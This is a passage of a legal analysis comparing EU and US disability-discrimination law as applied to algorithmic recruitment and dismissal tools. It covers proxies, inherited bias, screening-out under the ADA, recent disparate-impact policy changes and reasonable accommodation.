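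Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, finds the CJEU more flexible but not very consistent. In *Hay* (2013), an employer gave benefits to employees who married, when same-sex couples in France could not marry. The court found direct discrimination, even though the rule also excluded opposite-sex couples in civil partnerships. In *Bedi* (2018), by contrast, a rule affected disabled workers along with other people entitled to early retirement, and the court held that it was not inseparably linked to disability.

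Parviainen suggests asking what share of the people disadvantaged by a proxy belong to the protected group, and what share of that group the proxy excludes. If either share is close to 100 per cent, the proxy may be inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. She applies this test to a real CV tool that, according to an audit, favoured people named Jared. Most men are not called Jared either, but almost every woman fails the criterion, so she concludes that it is inextricably linked to sex. The test seems too easy to meet, because a criterion that nearly everyone fails will exclude nearly all of any group, including disabled people, even if it has nothing to do with them. Her conclusion also depends on Jared being a man's name.

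Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues suggest that a statistical association is not enough for direct discrimination, and that the claimant should be able to say that the criterion would not have applied to her but for her protected characteristic. They admit that this simplifies the case law. They also distinguish between whether a proxy can reveal a characteristic and whether the model uses that information. A CV may reveal that an applicant is blind, but there is direct discrimination on this basis only if the revealing detail significantly influences her score.

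Disability makes the overlap particularly hard to measure because disabled people have so few traits in common. A supplier could truthfully report that no field in its data correlates strongly with disability, even if one entry in one field identifies a disabled person almost perfectly. Weerts and colleagues found a similar pattern for sex in American census data on 48,842 people. The "relationship" field's association with sex was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, although practically everyone recorded as "husband" was male. On a CV, "guide dog user" could identify a disabled person in the same way. Several harmless facts may also identify someone when a model combines them, and it is unclear how complicated a combination courts will accept as a proxy.

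### Can a model inherit direct discrimination?

Most European scholars have treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this focus is too narrow. Part of their case concerns inextricably linked proxies. The more ambitious part concerns models that learned from biased people, and it does not require such a proxy. Applied to disability, it runs as follows:

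1. A decision can be direct discrimination even if the decision-maker does not realise that disability influenced it.
2. Disability need only have been one of the causes of the worse treatment.
3. Recruiters who unconsciously marked down disabled applicants therefore discriminated directly.
4. A model trained on their choices learns to prefer the traits of the people they preferred, so it reproduces their bias.
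5. The employer is responsible for a hiring decision whether a person or a program makes it.

If all this is right, an employer that uses the model discriminates directly and cannot rely on objective justification.

The first two premises rest mainly on British cases, which do not bind the CJEU. The CJEU's own ruling in *CHEZ* (2015) gives them some support. An electricity company had put its meters out of reach in a largely Roma district. The CJEU said that this could be direct discrimination if the company introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to ethnic origin, even though the practice applied to everyone in the district. But the court also spoke of ethnic origin having "determined" the decision, which may be a stricter test than requiring it to be one of several causes.

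The fourth premise is more controversial, because a model calculates a score without regarding anything as a reason. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards a protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, which Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth themselves helped write, leaves this form of discrimination aside. It explains that judges have dealt with unconscious bias intuitively and have not produced a clear test that anyone could apply to a machine.

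They reply that courts cannot observe a recruiter's reasons either and have to infer them from her behaviour, and that people are good at inventing respectable explanations afterwards. Kelly-Lyth argues that investigators can examine a model's training data more closely than they could ever examine a person's past. This is a good answer for a model trained on one company's hiring records, but a weaker one for a CV screener built on a large language model, whose training data may be unknown. Parviainen considers letting courts presume that such a model absorbed human prejudice, but she acknowledges that this may go further than *CHEZ* and that employers may be unable to clean the data. Carter (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates* that machine learning prevents claimants from making a prima facie case of direct discrimination.

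Another objection is that the model may have learned something true about merit. Suppose it scores fluent speakers higher for a telephone sales job. Fluent speakers may sell more because they explain the product better, or because customers hang up on people who stammer. In the second case the model predicts the customers' prejudice, and *Bougnaoui* suggests that an employer cannot rely on that. Kelly-Lyth concedes that merit and social preference are hard to separate, but it helps to know what the developers trained the model to predict. Managers' ratings may themselves be biased, but if the model predicts the number of errors in an accountant's ledgers, it is much less plausible that it inherited a recruiter's prejudice.

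Critics also worry that the argument removes the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. In *Kalliri* (2017), the CJEU treated a minimum height of 1.70 metres for Greek police recruits as indirect discrimination against women, because the rule did not depend on sex. If a model learned the same preference for height from sexist recruiters, under the argument this would be direct discrimination, and the police would lose the chance to justify it. *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination* argues more generally that some conventional distinctions between direct and indirect discrimination do not seem to apply to algorithms.

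Kelly-Lyth answers that the line was always blurred and that software has only made this easier to see. The history of a rule also already matters in cases about human decisions, as *CHEZ* shows. Still, an employer can usually find out why it adopted a height rule, but it may have no access to the decisions behind a model it bought. The argument is therefore most convincing when the employer trained the tool on its own recruiters' choices and there is independent evidence that those recruiters were biased.

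### Four inputs under both laws

These examples illustrate the differences. In each, an input lowers the applicant's score and the recruiter sees only the result.

An applicant declares on a form that she has epilepsy, and the model deducts points for it. In the EU this is direct discrimination unless Article 4 applies. In the United States the employer would cite *Raytheon* and argue that the recruiter did not know about her epilepsy. That case differs because its no-rehire rule did not refer to addiction, while this model uses epilepsy in its calculation. She can argue that the model is equivalent to a written policy of deducting points for epilepsy, which would be disparate treatment. Her argument is stronger, although an American court could still require evidence that somebody intended the result.

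The laws diverge more over awards on CVs, which researchers have used to test language models for disability bias. Suppose a hiring model marks down a deaf applicant for listing a leadership prize from a deaf people's organisation. In the EU, she has a strong claim of direct discrimination if only deaf people can win the prize, because it then resembles the pregnancy in *Dekker*. Her claim is weaker if hearing volunteers can win it too. Parviainen gives a similar example of a tool that rejects CVs containing the word "maternity", which would also reject a man who had worked on a maternity ward. In the United States, the eligibility rules matter less than whether anyone at the company meant to avoid deaf people. If the model only learned that the prize was associated with low ratings, she will struggle to prove disparate treatment.

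A third applicant has a two-year gap in employment because she was being treated for cancer. Other people have gaps because they raised children, studied or lost their jobs, so the gap is probably not inextricably linked to disability. An American employer could present its preference for continuous employment as a neutral reason under *Raytheon*. Her more natural claim under both laws would therefore be about the criterion's effects. The exception would be if the model was trained on the decisions of recruiters who marked people down because they suspected illness. She would then have a direct discrimination claim in the EU if a court accepted Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth's argument. The recruiters' original decisions would violate American law, but she would still need to connect their motive to the employer's later use of the model.

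The last applicant is the accounts analyst who had a stroke. In his video interview, a transcription system turns his good but slurred answer into nonsense, and another model scores the transcript. An American court is unlikely to find disparate treatment, because nobody held his disability against him. In the EU, he could argue that the transcript would have been accurate if not for his impairment. But British courts have held that a characteristic can be part of the background without being the reason for the treatment. The system may also misread people with strong accents or poor microphones, which would weaken his argument.

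The argument about inherited bias does not help him either if the system works badly for him because its training data contained too few people who speak as he does. Kelly-Lyth discusses the same problem in facial recognition that works badly for black women. She thinks it is artificial to deny that they are disadvantaged on grounds of race and sex, but accepts that existing interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover such cases. For now, under either law, he would do better to challenge the interview as a test that excludes him, or to ask for another way to take it.

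## Neutral criteria that exclude disabled people, and when they are justified

A claimant who challenges a test for its effects does not need to show why the employer adopted it. The accounts analyst therefore does not need to prove what the recruiter knew about his stroke. He can argue that the video interview kept him out of a job he could do, and that the employer cannot justify using it. In the United States his claim is that the interview screens him out, and in the EU that it is indirect discrimination.

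### Three clauses of the ADA

Three of the seven forms of discrimination listed in section 12112(b) of the U.S. Code deal with neutral rules and tests.

Paragraph (6), which bans screening out, fits hiring software best. It applies to tests and "other selection criteria" that exclude, or "tend to" exclude, a disabled person or a class of disabled people. A score computed from a CV is a selection criterion. The employer has a defence if the criterion, "as used by the covered entity", is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. The defence therefore depends on how the particular employer uses the criterion for the particular job. A supplier's study showing that a reasoning game predicts sales at call centres does little to justify using the game to choose accountants.

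The words "tend to" are useful because much software ranks people without formally rejecting anyone. Suppose the analyst's employment gap moves him from 20th place to 45th, and the recruiter reads only the first 30 CVs. The tool has in effect rejected him, although no rule excluded people with gaps. If the gap moves him from third to ninth and he still gets an interview, he has probably lost nothing he can sue over.

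Paragraph (3) covers more than selection. It forbids "standards, criteria, or methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating, which could include software that assigns shifts or sets the pace of work in a warehouse. It also forbids methods that perpetuate the discrimination of others "subject to common administrative control". Congress wrote this in 1990 without machine learning in mind, but the wording fits a parent company that trains a promotion model on ratings from its subsidiaries, if the managers there marked disabled staff down. An American claimant might therefore use it to challenge bias that a model inherits from its training data, which European scholars have tried to bring under direct discrimination.

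Paragraph (7), which requires a test to measure the skill in question and not the applicant's impairment, covers only impaired "sensory, manual, or speaking skills". It omits cognitive and psychiatric conditions, so an autistic candidate who fails an exercise in matching facial expressions would normally have to rely on paragraph (6). A supplier's description of its product can also affect the outcome, because paragraph (7) excepts tests that purport to measure the impaired skill itself. If the video interview is supposed to measure "analytical thinking", the analyst's slurred speech should not lower his score. If the supplier calls the same quality "spoken communication", the exception may apply, and the analyst would then return to paragraph (6) and ask why an accounts analyst needs a high score for spoken communication.

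### A claim by one person

A claimant alleging disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act must show that a practice affects groups differently. The ADA's reference to "an individual" removes that requirement, at least on its face. The EEOC's interpretive guidance, reproduced in Corada's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, likewise defines disparate impact under Title I of the ADA as an adverse impact on one disabled individual or a disproportionately negative impact on a class.

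A federal court in Pennsylvania applied this reading in *Oross v. Kutztown University*, summarised in William Goren's *ADA Disparate Impact Claims* (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2024). Oross, a tenured psychology professor, had recently had a heart transplant and took drugs that suppressed his immune system. He asked to teach remotely in autumn 2021 because of COVID-19. The university refused and insisted that he return to full duties in person. He used up his paid leave and then went without pay.

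Oross sued the university under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which uses Title I's standards for employment cases. The court first ruled against him on disparate impact, then reversed itself. He had to identify the policy, show that he was harmed and show that the policy caused the harm, but he needed no statistics or evidence about anyone else. The university argued that moving a class online would fundamentally alter it. The court was not persuaded, because the university ran about 1,700 classes a semester and most would have stayed in person.

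Other courts have been less generous. In *Lopez v. Pacific Maritime Association* (2011), the Ninth Circuit considered a rule that permanently barred applicants for dock work who had once failed a drug test. Lopez had since recovered from his addiction, but the court rejected his disparate impact claim because he had no evidence that the rule disproportionately excluded recovered addicts. In *Leskovisek v. Illinois Department of Transportation* (2020), a federal court in Illinois barred the plaintiffs from arguing disparate impact at trial but let them use paragraph (6) for "a disparate treatment type of claim".

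The disagreement may matter less when the link between disability and failure is obvious, as when a blind applicant fails a visual memory game. An applicant with depression who gets a low score for "resilience" has a harder case, because many people without depression get low scores too. A court might accept a doctor's evidence about her, or it might follow *Lopez* and ask how other people with depression scored.

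Paragraph (6) also allows claims on behalf of a class. In *EEOC v. Dolgencorp* (2022, available on Justia), a federal court in Alabama analysed such a claim by applicants who said Dollar General had used medical examinations to screen them out. Class claims should suit screening software in one respect, because every applicant faces the same criteria. But a game that screens out one applicant because of her tremor may screen out another because of his dyslexia, and a court may doubt that they have the same complaint.

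### What the employer must show

Section 12113(a) adds a third part to the defence in paragraph (6), requiring the employer to show that "such performance cannot be accomplished by reasonable accommodation".

The EEOC's guidance describes an employer choosing between two equally qualified candidates, one of them blind. The employer hires the sighted candidate, who has a driver's licence, because it thinks it would be convenient to have someone who could occasionally run errands by car. Driving is not essential to the job, and the licence requirement screens out the blind candidate, so the employer has to justify it. Convenience is a weak justification. The guidance adds that a justified criterion may still fail the third part of the defence. For example, an employer may have good reason to interview everyone, but it cannot reject a deaf applicant for being unable to take part in the usual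 way, because it could provide an interpreter.

Courts have sometimes made exclusionary criteria hard to justify. United Parcel Service refused to let deaf employees drive its lighter vans, although the government's hearing standard applied only to heavier vehicles. In *Bates v. United Parcel Service* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a job-related standard must fairly and accurately measure the individual's actual ability to perform the essential functions of the job. To qualify as a business necessity, the standard must also "substantially promote" the needs of the business. An employer would struggle to show that a tool based on a weak correlation between typing rhythm and performance reviews meets either requirement.

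For safety criteria, the employer must also show, according to the guidance, that the particular person would pose a "direct threat". A haulage company therefore could not reject a driver with diabetes merely because a model assigns a higher accident risk to people who take insulin. Under section 12113(c) of the U.S. Code, an employer must justify any criterion based on uncorrected eyesight. This could affect a gaze-tracking test that works only if candidates take off their glasses.

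The guidance has one large exception, for leave policies. A rule that nobody may take leave in the first six months of a job cannot be challenged for disparate impact, although the employer may have to grant leave to a disabled employee as an accommodation. Employers whose software counts absences will probably try to rely on this exception.

### Indirect discrimination under the Directive

Kelly-Lyth sees no difficulty in treating an algorithm as a "provision, criterion or practice" under the Directive's definition of indirect discrimination in Article 2(2)(b). The definition refers to people with "a particular disability", which should help those whose disabilities are uncommon. Even if a supplier shows that disabled applicants do as well as everyone else on average, blind applicants can still complain that all blind applicants fail. But the definition also uses the plural "persons", so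 a lone claimant usually has to explain how the criterion affects others with her disability.

A disabled claimant may be able to show without statistics that a neutral criterion puts disabled people at a disadvantage. *HK Danmark* concerned a Danish law that let employers dismiss any employee on one month's notice, instead of a longer period, if the employee had been off sick with pay for 120 days in the past twelve months. The CJEU reasoned that a disabled worker is more likely to reach 120 days, because she can fall ill like anyone else and can also have an illness connected with her disability. This reasoning fits a model that deducts points for sick days and, a little less closely, one that deducts points for gaps in employment.

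The CJEU held that an employer could not use the shorter notice period if the employee was absent because the employer had failed to make accommodations, such as shorter hours. Otherwise, the law could stand if it had a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary. Denmark argued that the shorter notice period encouraged employers to hire and keep people who were likely to be ill often. The court accepted that this aim could be legitimate and left the Danish courts to decide whether the law went further than necessary. In *Ruiz Conejero* (2018), it accepted that combating absenteeism could also be a legitimate aim, but told the Spanish court to consider the risk to disabled workers, who may find it harder to return to work.

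In *Pauni* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that a uniform limit on sick leave can be lawful. The Italian rules in that case let a sick worker keep their job for 180 paid days in a calendar year and request 120 more days without pay, with no separate rules for disabled workers. The court held that the Directive permits this if the rules go no further than necessary to ensure that staff are able and available to work, and do not obstruct the duty of reasonable accommodation. It added that the extra 120 days did not count as reasonable accommodation. An employer could therefore let software count sick days, but it would be risky to let it send a dismissal letter on day 181 before anyone had considered whether the worker was disabled and what might have helped them return.

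The Directive gives employers two defences to a claim of indirect discrimination. Point (i) is objective justification. Under point (ii), which applies only to disability, a criterion is not indirectly discriminatory if national law obliges the employer to take appropriate measures, in line with the duty of reasonable accommodation, to eliminate the disadvantage. Read literally, point (ii) would let every employer escape liability, whether or not it had taken any measures, because every member state must impose that duty. The CJEU's ruling in *Nobel Plastiques Ibérica* (2019) avoids that result.

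### Two disputes about choosing whom to dismiss

DW, as the judgment calls her, worked for a Spanish manufacturer of plastic parts and had a painful elbow condition. When the company decided to cut jobs, it selected workers for dismissal who had low productivity, low versatility (they could fill few of the company's posts) and high absence. DW met these criteria, and the company dismissed her in 2017. A court in Barcelona asked the CJEU whether this was discrimination.

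The CJEU saw no direct discrimination, because the company had applied the same criteria to everyone. But disabled workers are more likely than others to have low productivity, to be unable to fill some posts and to be absent. The court held that dismissing a disabled worker on these criteria is indirect discrimination unless the employer first provided reasonable accommodation. It left the Spanish court to decide whether DW was disabled under the Directive and whether the company had adapted her work sufficiently.

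The company did this without sophisticated software, but the ruling applies well to automated scoring. An employer must give a disabled worker a fair chance of a better score before it treats a low one as a reason to dismiss her, so it is too late to first consider accommodation when she complains about her dismissal.

A lawsuit that 26 former employees filed against Meta in federal court in Oakland on 13 July 2026 raises similar issues. They allege that AI-powered software disproportionately selected people who had disabilities or had taken medical leave for mass layoffs. Meta had announced that it would lay off 10 per cent of its workforce, or nearly 8,000 people, beginning in May. According to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions* (2026), the former employees say that Meta relied on factors such as productivity and AI token usage,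 a measure of how much someone uses an AI model. Curl's *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* (2026) reports the allegation that people on protected leave received lower scores because they produced less activity for the systems to measure.

A Meta spokesperson said that the claims lack merit and that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". That is a good answer if managers did not use the scores at all, but a much weaker one if they looked at the scores before deciding, because paragraph (6) covers selection criteria whether a person or a program applies them. The plaintiffs will have to find out whether managers used the scores.

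In Europe the plaintiffs could cite *Nobel Plastiques*, where productivity and absence were both at issue, and ask what Meta did for its disabled employees before it compared them with their colleagues. Token usage is a new measure, but it would also penalize absence if Meta counted total use over a period that included someone's medical leave. Meta could easily count only the weeks each person worked, so it would be hard to argue that the cruder measure was necessary. But an employee who uses a screen reader might use AI tools less because they work badly with it, and this adjustment would not correct for that.

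In the United States, the plaintiffs could use paragraph (6), and section 12113(a) leads to a similar question about accommodation. Meta could invoke the exception for leave policies. The plaintiffs would reply that they are complaining about a measure that counted their leave against them after Meta had granted it, not about how much leave they got. Such a measure looks more like a selection criterion. They also rely on medical leave and pregnancy laws, which some of them may need because a person can take medical leave for an illness that is not a disability.

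### "The model predicts who will do well"

An employer will often defend its model by saying that it works. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whose argument Kelly-Lyth sets out, thinks that this defence will usually succeed under EU law. He argues that predicting who will be a good employee will often count as a legitimate aim. A reasonably accurate model will probably beat any method based on human judgement, so the employer can plausibly say that no similarly effective alternative exists. Hacker also thinks that the employer need not explain why the factors behind the score are relevant. Pablo Martínez-Ramil likewise concludes that machine learning systems will pass the CJEU's proportionality test in most scenarios.

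Kelly-Lyth mainly objects that accuracy depends on what the model is built to predict. She imagines a tool that gives applicants a "suitability score" after finding that successful employees speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports. High scorers later get good reviews and quick promotions from their managers. If those managers favour men, the tool accurately predicts the results of an unfair process. A court could ask the employer to explain why each trait is an appropriate basis for choosing staff. It could also reject the employer's aim if the tool is meant to find people who fit the company's existing culture.

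Michael Selmi doubts that an American court would accept an employer's statement that an algorithm has identified traits correlated with success without further explanation, especially if the developers used biased data. Kelly-Lyth admits that European courts may not have demanded such explanations so far, but argues that the legislation allows them to.

The CJEU's ruling on Greece's minimum height for police recruits gives her some support. Greece defended the requirement by arguing that police work can require physical force. The court answered that strength is not necessarily linked to height, and that Greece could test candidates' physical abilities directly. By the same reasoning, an employer that wants accurate bookkeeping should set a bookkeeping exercise, even if how fast an applicant moves the mouse slightly predicts accuracy. Hacker's argument is stronger for qualities that an employer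 cannot test directly in an afternoon, such as whether someone will still be reliable in three years.

A company's records may contain very few people with any given impairment, a problem that is less acute for sex. Suppose an employer tests its model on 1,000 current staff, ten of whom have a speech impairment. The model wrongly predicts that all ten will perform badly, and it is right about 960 of the other 990. The employer could truthfully tell a court that the model is 96 per cent accurate, but that figure would be worthless as evidence about the accounts analyst. The records also omit everyone the company turned away. If it has never hired anyone who speaks as the analyst does, it cannot tell from its own data whether the model is right about him. Gerard Quinn, then the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, warned that a recruitment algorithm trained on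 historic data may "consolidate societal barriers" to hiring disabled people.

Even perfect data about current staff would not be enough for the defence, because a model trained on it learns how people perform in the workplace as it is. Section 12113(a) and *Nobel Plastiques* both require the employer to consider how the person could perform with reasonable accommodation, and past records show that only if the company accommodated the people in them. Hacker's argument is therefore less convincing for disability than for other grounds, but it should still hold for an employer that tests a skill the job requires and offers the test in a form the applicant can use.

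An employer may instead concede that its tool is imperfect but argue that its managers were worse. Kelly-Lyth contrasts an employer that replaces managers' reviews with software because it worries about implicit bias with one that keeps the reviews because it worries about biased software. Both reasons are respectable. She argues that an employer should use a less biased and equally accurate system where one is reasonably available, and that it should arguably also make reasonable efforts to reduce the bias in the system it has. She adds that a wish to save money is unlikely to be a sufficient justification by itself. Comparing average bias may overlook what matters to a disabled applicant, because a manager who is unfair to many people might still notice that a candidate is struggling with a test's controls and offer him another way to take it.

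### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact. Closing a charge ends the government's investigation, but the agency issues a notice that allows the worker to sue.

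The EEOC's enforcement plan of June 2026 made the change lasting. According to K&L Gates' *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Releases Revised National Enforcement Plan* (2026), the agency reasoned that intentional discrimination is inherently more egregious than unintentional disparities caused by neutral policies.

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued on 9 June 2026, concluded that they were not.

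The opinion's argument is about race. The Office reasoned that if employers are liable whenever a neutral test has unequal results, they will track their test results by race and adjust their decisions to avoid being sued. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done best. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The Constitution forbids the government from discriminating by race without an exceptionally strong justification, and the Office argued that it also forbids the government from pushing employers to do so.

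To save Title VII from being unconstitutional, the Office read it narrowly. On this reading, unequal results matter only as evidence that the employer probably discriminated on purpose. It set three limits:

1. An employer can show business necessity if the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumptively job-related.
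2. The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
3. The claimant must identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well, taking account of cost, with less disparate impact.

The Office also condemned the EEOC's guidelines on validating tests as far too burdensome. The guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of validation study. They cover race, sex and ethnic group, so they never determined what an employer must prove when a disabled applicant challenges a test. Still, employers may now have less reason to study their tests, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion had complicated decisions about whether to keep checking for unintentional bias. An employer that stops checking will have less evidence that its test is job-related if a disabled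 applicant sues.

### Does the argument reach the ADA?

The opinion does not discuss the ADA, and most of its reasoning does not fit disability well. American courts apply their strictest review to racial classifications but uphold a government's distinctions based on disability if they are rational. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel accepted this more lenient standard for disability in a second opinion nine days later, *Application of the Rehabilitation Act and Americans with Disabilities Act* (2026). In a footnote to the first opinion, the office had set age discrimination aside for much the same reason, writing that age is not a "suspect class" and that disparate impact liability for age therefore does not raise the same problems.

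An employer that worries about excluding disabled people is also in a different position from New Haven, which could not favour black firefighters without discriminating against white ones. Under section 12201(g) of the ADA, people without a disability cannot claim discrimination for lacking one. The duty of accommodation also requires employers to treat disabled people differently, which can include giving a disabled applicant extra time on a test.

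The two statutes also differ in wording. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact liability under Title VII by interpretation in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a decision the Office of Legal Counsel treats as controversial, and Congress added it to the statute only in 1991. Since 1990, the ADA has expressly prohibited criteria that screen out disabled people, and in *Raytheon* the Supreme Court cited paragraphs (3) and (6) when it said that the ADA allows disparate impact claims. The Office's third limit also conflicts with section 12113(a). The Office would make claimants prove that a better alternative exists, whereas the ADA makes the employer show that no reasonable accommodation would work.

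Employers have one promising argument, which is that Title VII and the ADA use nearly the same phrase, "job-related for the position in question" and consistent with "business necessity". If courts accept that a convenient practice meets this standard under Title VII, employers will argue that it also does under the ADA. That reading would reverse the result in the EEOC's driver's licence example, where the employer wanted a licence because it was convenient. The claimant would answer that the Office chose the weaker meaning to avoid a constitutional problem with race, that disability raises no such problem, and that the employer must still address accommodation.

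The second opinion could help both claimants and defendants. It concerns whether states must care for people with mental disabilities in the community rather than in institutions, and it interprets "discrimination" in Title II and Section 504 narrowly, partly because neither provision defines the word. It contrasts Title II with Titles I and III, which expressly list segregation as a form of discrimination. By the same reasoning, a court should give full effect to Title I's express ban on screening out. But the opinion also cites Justice Thomas's doubts about whether Section 504 prohibits unintentional discrimination at all. Defendants are likely to repeat those doubts against claimants who, like Oross, sue under Section 504, although Oross could point to the provision that applies Title I's standards to employment cases.

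### What private claimants keep

The first opinion does not bind courts. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that it does not amend Title VII. The National Women's Law Center, which opposes the opinion, points out in *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* that the case law on other civil rights statutes is unchanged, and warns that employers who follow the opinion do so at their own risk. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, agrees that employers can still be liable but expects employers to use the government's arguments in court.

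A disabled applicant can therefore still sue under paragraphs (3), (6) and (7). She must first file a charge with the EEOC, but the agency does not have to agree with her. However, she loses an investigator with the power to demand documents before any lawsuit begins, which matters a great deal when the evidence is inside a supplier's software.

Limits on damages make this loss worse. Under section 1981a of title 42, a claimant can recover compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, but not for a practice that is unlawful because of its disparate impact. If the analyst wins only on the effect of the video interview, he can probably get back pay, an order to reconsider him or change the test, and his lawyer's fees. Back pay may be small for an applicant who soon found another job. In *Oross*, according to Illinois Lawyer Now, the professor could not recover damages for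 emotional distress either, because the Supreme Court has ruled them out under Section 504. Few lawyers will analyze a hiring model for one client on those terms, so private cases about screening out are likely to be class actions or to include a claim that the employer refused an accommodation.

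## Reasonable accommodation when software makes the assessment

An applicant can ask for an accommodation without claiming that anything is wrong with the test. The accounts analyst might accept that video interviews work well for most people and ask to answer in writing. If the employer refuses, he has a separate claim, which in the United States can be worth more than a claim about the interview's effects. Section 1981a allows compensatory and punitive damages for a failure to accommodate, unless the employer made a good-faith effort to find a solution with him.

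### The duty in American law

Section 12112(b)(5) of the U.S. Code requires an employer to accommodate the "known physical or mental limitations" of an otherwise qualified applicant or employee unless it can show that doing so would cause undue hardship. It also forbids an employer to turn someone down because it would have to accommodate them. A recruiter who receives a request for an interpreter and picks another candidate to avoid providing one breaks the second rule, even without refusing the request.

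The ADA's definition of reasonable accommodation mentions adjusting examinations and providing readers or interpreters, so it covers hiring tests. Undue hardship means significant difficulty or expense, judged by the cost of the change and the employer's size, resources and type of business. An hour of a recruiter's time would hardly meet that standard at a company with thousands of staff. Paying a supplier to rebuild its software for one applicant might, but the employer would still have to consider cheaper changes.

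Under the EEOC's regulations, an employer and an applicant may need an "interactive process", an informal discussion of what the barrier is and what would remove it. The applicant is entitled to a change that works, though not necessarily the one she prefers, and she has to keep taking part in the discussion. Human Resources Director's *Appeals court sides with employer that rejected deaf ambulance driver* (2026) reports a case that an applicant lost after breaking off the discussion. On an automated hiring site there may be nobody to talk to, and exchanging messages with a chatbot that always replies with a link to the test is unlikely to count as a discussion.

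The government is also most likely to help an applicant whose claim is about accommodation. The EEOC has stopped bringing disparate impact lawsuits, but it still pursues refusals to accommodate. In October, Romero (2026) reported one such case in *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter*.

### The duty in EU law

Article 5 of the Directive requires employers to take "appropriate measures, where needed in a particular case" so that a disabled person can get a job, do it or advance in it, unless the measures would impose a disproportionate burden. Under the Directive's preamble, courts should judge the burden by considering the financial and other costs, the organisation's size and resources, and any public funding. If the state would pay for a sign language interpreter, even a small firm could not easily object to the fee.

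The CJEU has added little to that list. Waddington (2025), in *What Have We Learnt from the CJEU’s Case Law on Disability Discrimination*, found "no clear word" from the court on what makes a burden disproportionate. But she infers from one case that the employer must produce evidence of the burden, so an employer would need to do more than tell a blind applicant "our supplier doesn't support that".

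### Whether a refusal is itself discrimination

Under the ADA, failure to accommodate is itself discrimination, because Congress included it in the statute's list of forms of discrimination. The claimant does not have to prove a hostile motive or show how the employer treated anyone else. The CRPD's definition of discrimination also includes "denial of reasonable accommodation".

The Directive is less clear than the ADA about how to classify a refusal to accommodate. Article 2 covers direct and indirect discrimination, harassment and instructions to discriminate, but does not list refusal to accommodate. Article 5 imposes the duty to accommodate separately and does not specify what kind of wrong a breach is. The CJEU therefore used to examine accommodation as one step in another test. In *Nobel Plastiques* it asked whether accommodation would have prevented indirect discrimination. In two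 2021 cases, about a prison officer and a juror, it asked whether accommodation would have made a direct exclusion unnecessary.

In *HR Rail* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union came closer to treating a refusal of reasonable accommodation as a wrong in itself. It quoted the CRPD's definition and decided the case on Article 5 alone, but did not say that such a refusal is a separate form of discrimination under the Directive.

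The gap can matter in a lawsuit, because the Directive's rule on shifting the burden of proof refers to facts suggesting "direct or indirect discrimination". If an employer refuses an applicant extra time, she may have to show that she needed it and also argue that the time limit disadvantages people with her disability. Some national laws remove this difficulty. Belgium's, for instance, expressly lists refusal of reasonable accommodation as discrimination.

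### How far the European duty goes

HR Rail, which employs Belgium's railway staff, hired a trainee to maintain tracks. In December 2017 doctors diagnosed him with a heart condition that required a pacemaker, a device sensitive to the electromagnetic fields on railway tracks. The company's medical centre declared him permanently unfit for the job but able to do moderate work elsewhere. The company moved him to a warehouse, then dismissed him, explaining that it reassigned permanent staff who became disabled but not trainees.

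The CJEU held that reasonable accommodation can include moving a worker to another job, in a case where no adjustment could have made a railway worker fit to work on the tracks. The worker must have the competence, capability and availability for the new job, there must be at least one vacancy he could fill, and the move must not be a disproportionate burden. Waddington notes that the court did not extend the duty to creating a new post. The ADA also lists reassignment to a vacant position as a possible accommodation, although the EEOC limits it to existing employees.

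In *Ca Na Negreta* (2024), a Spanish waste-lorry driver had an accident at work, and his employer moved him to an easier driving post. When a court later recognised him as permanently incapable of his usual occupation, the company ended his contract, as Spanish law allowed. The CJEU held that the Directive rules out such a law unless it first requires the employer to "provide or maintain reasonable adjustments", in the translation quoted by the law firm Conesa Legal. Spain changed its law in 2025. The ruling left open how to measure the burden on the employer. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Can Disability Protection Change the Limits on the Termination of Employment Contracts?* suggests that a worker's incapacity benefit might be relevant to measuring it.

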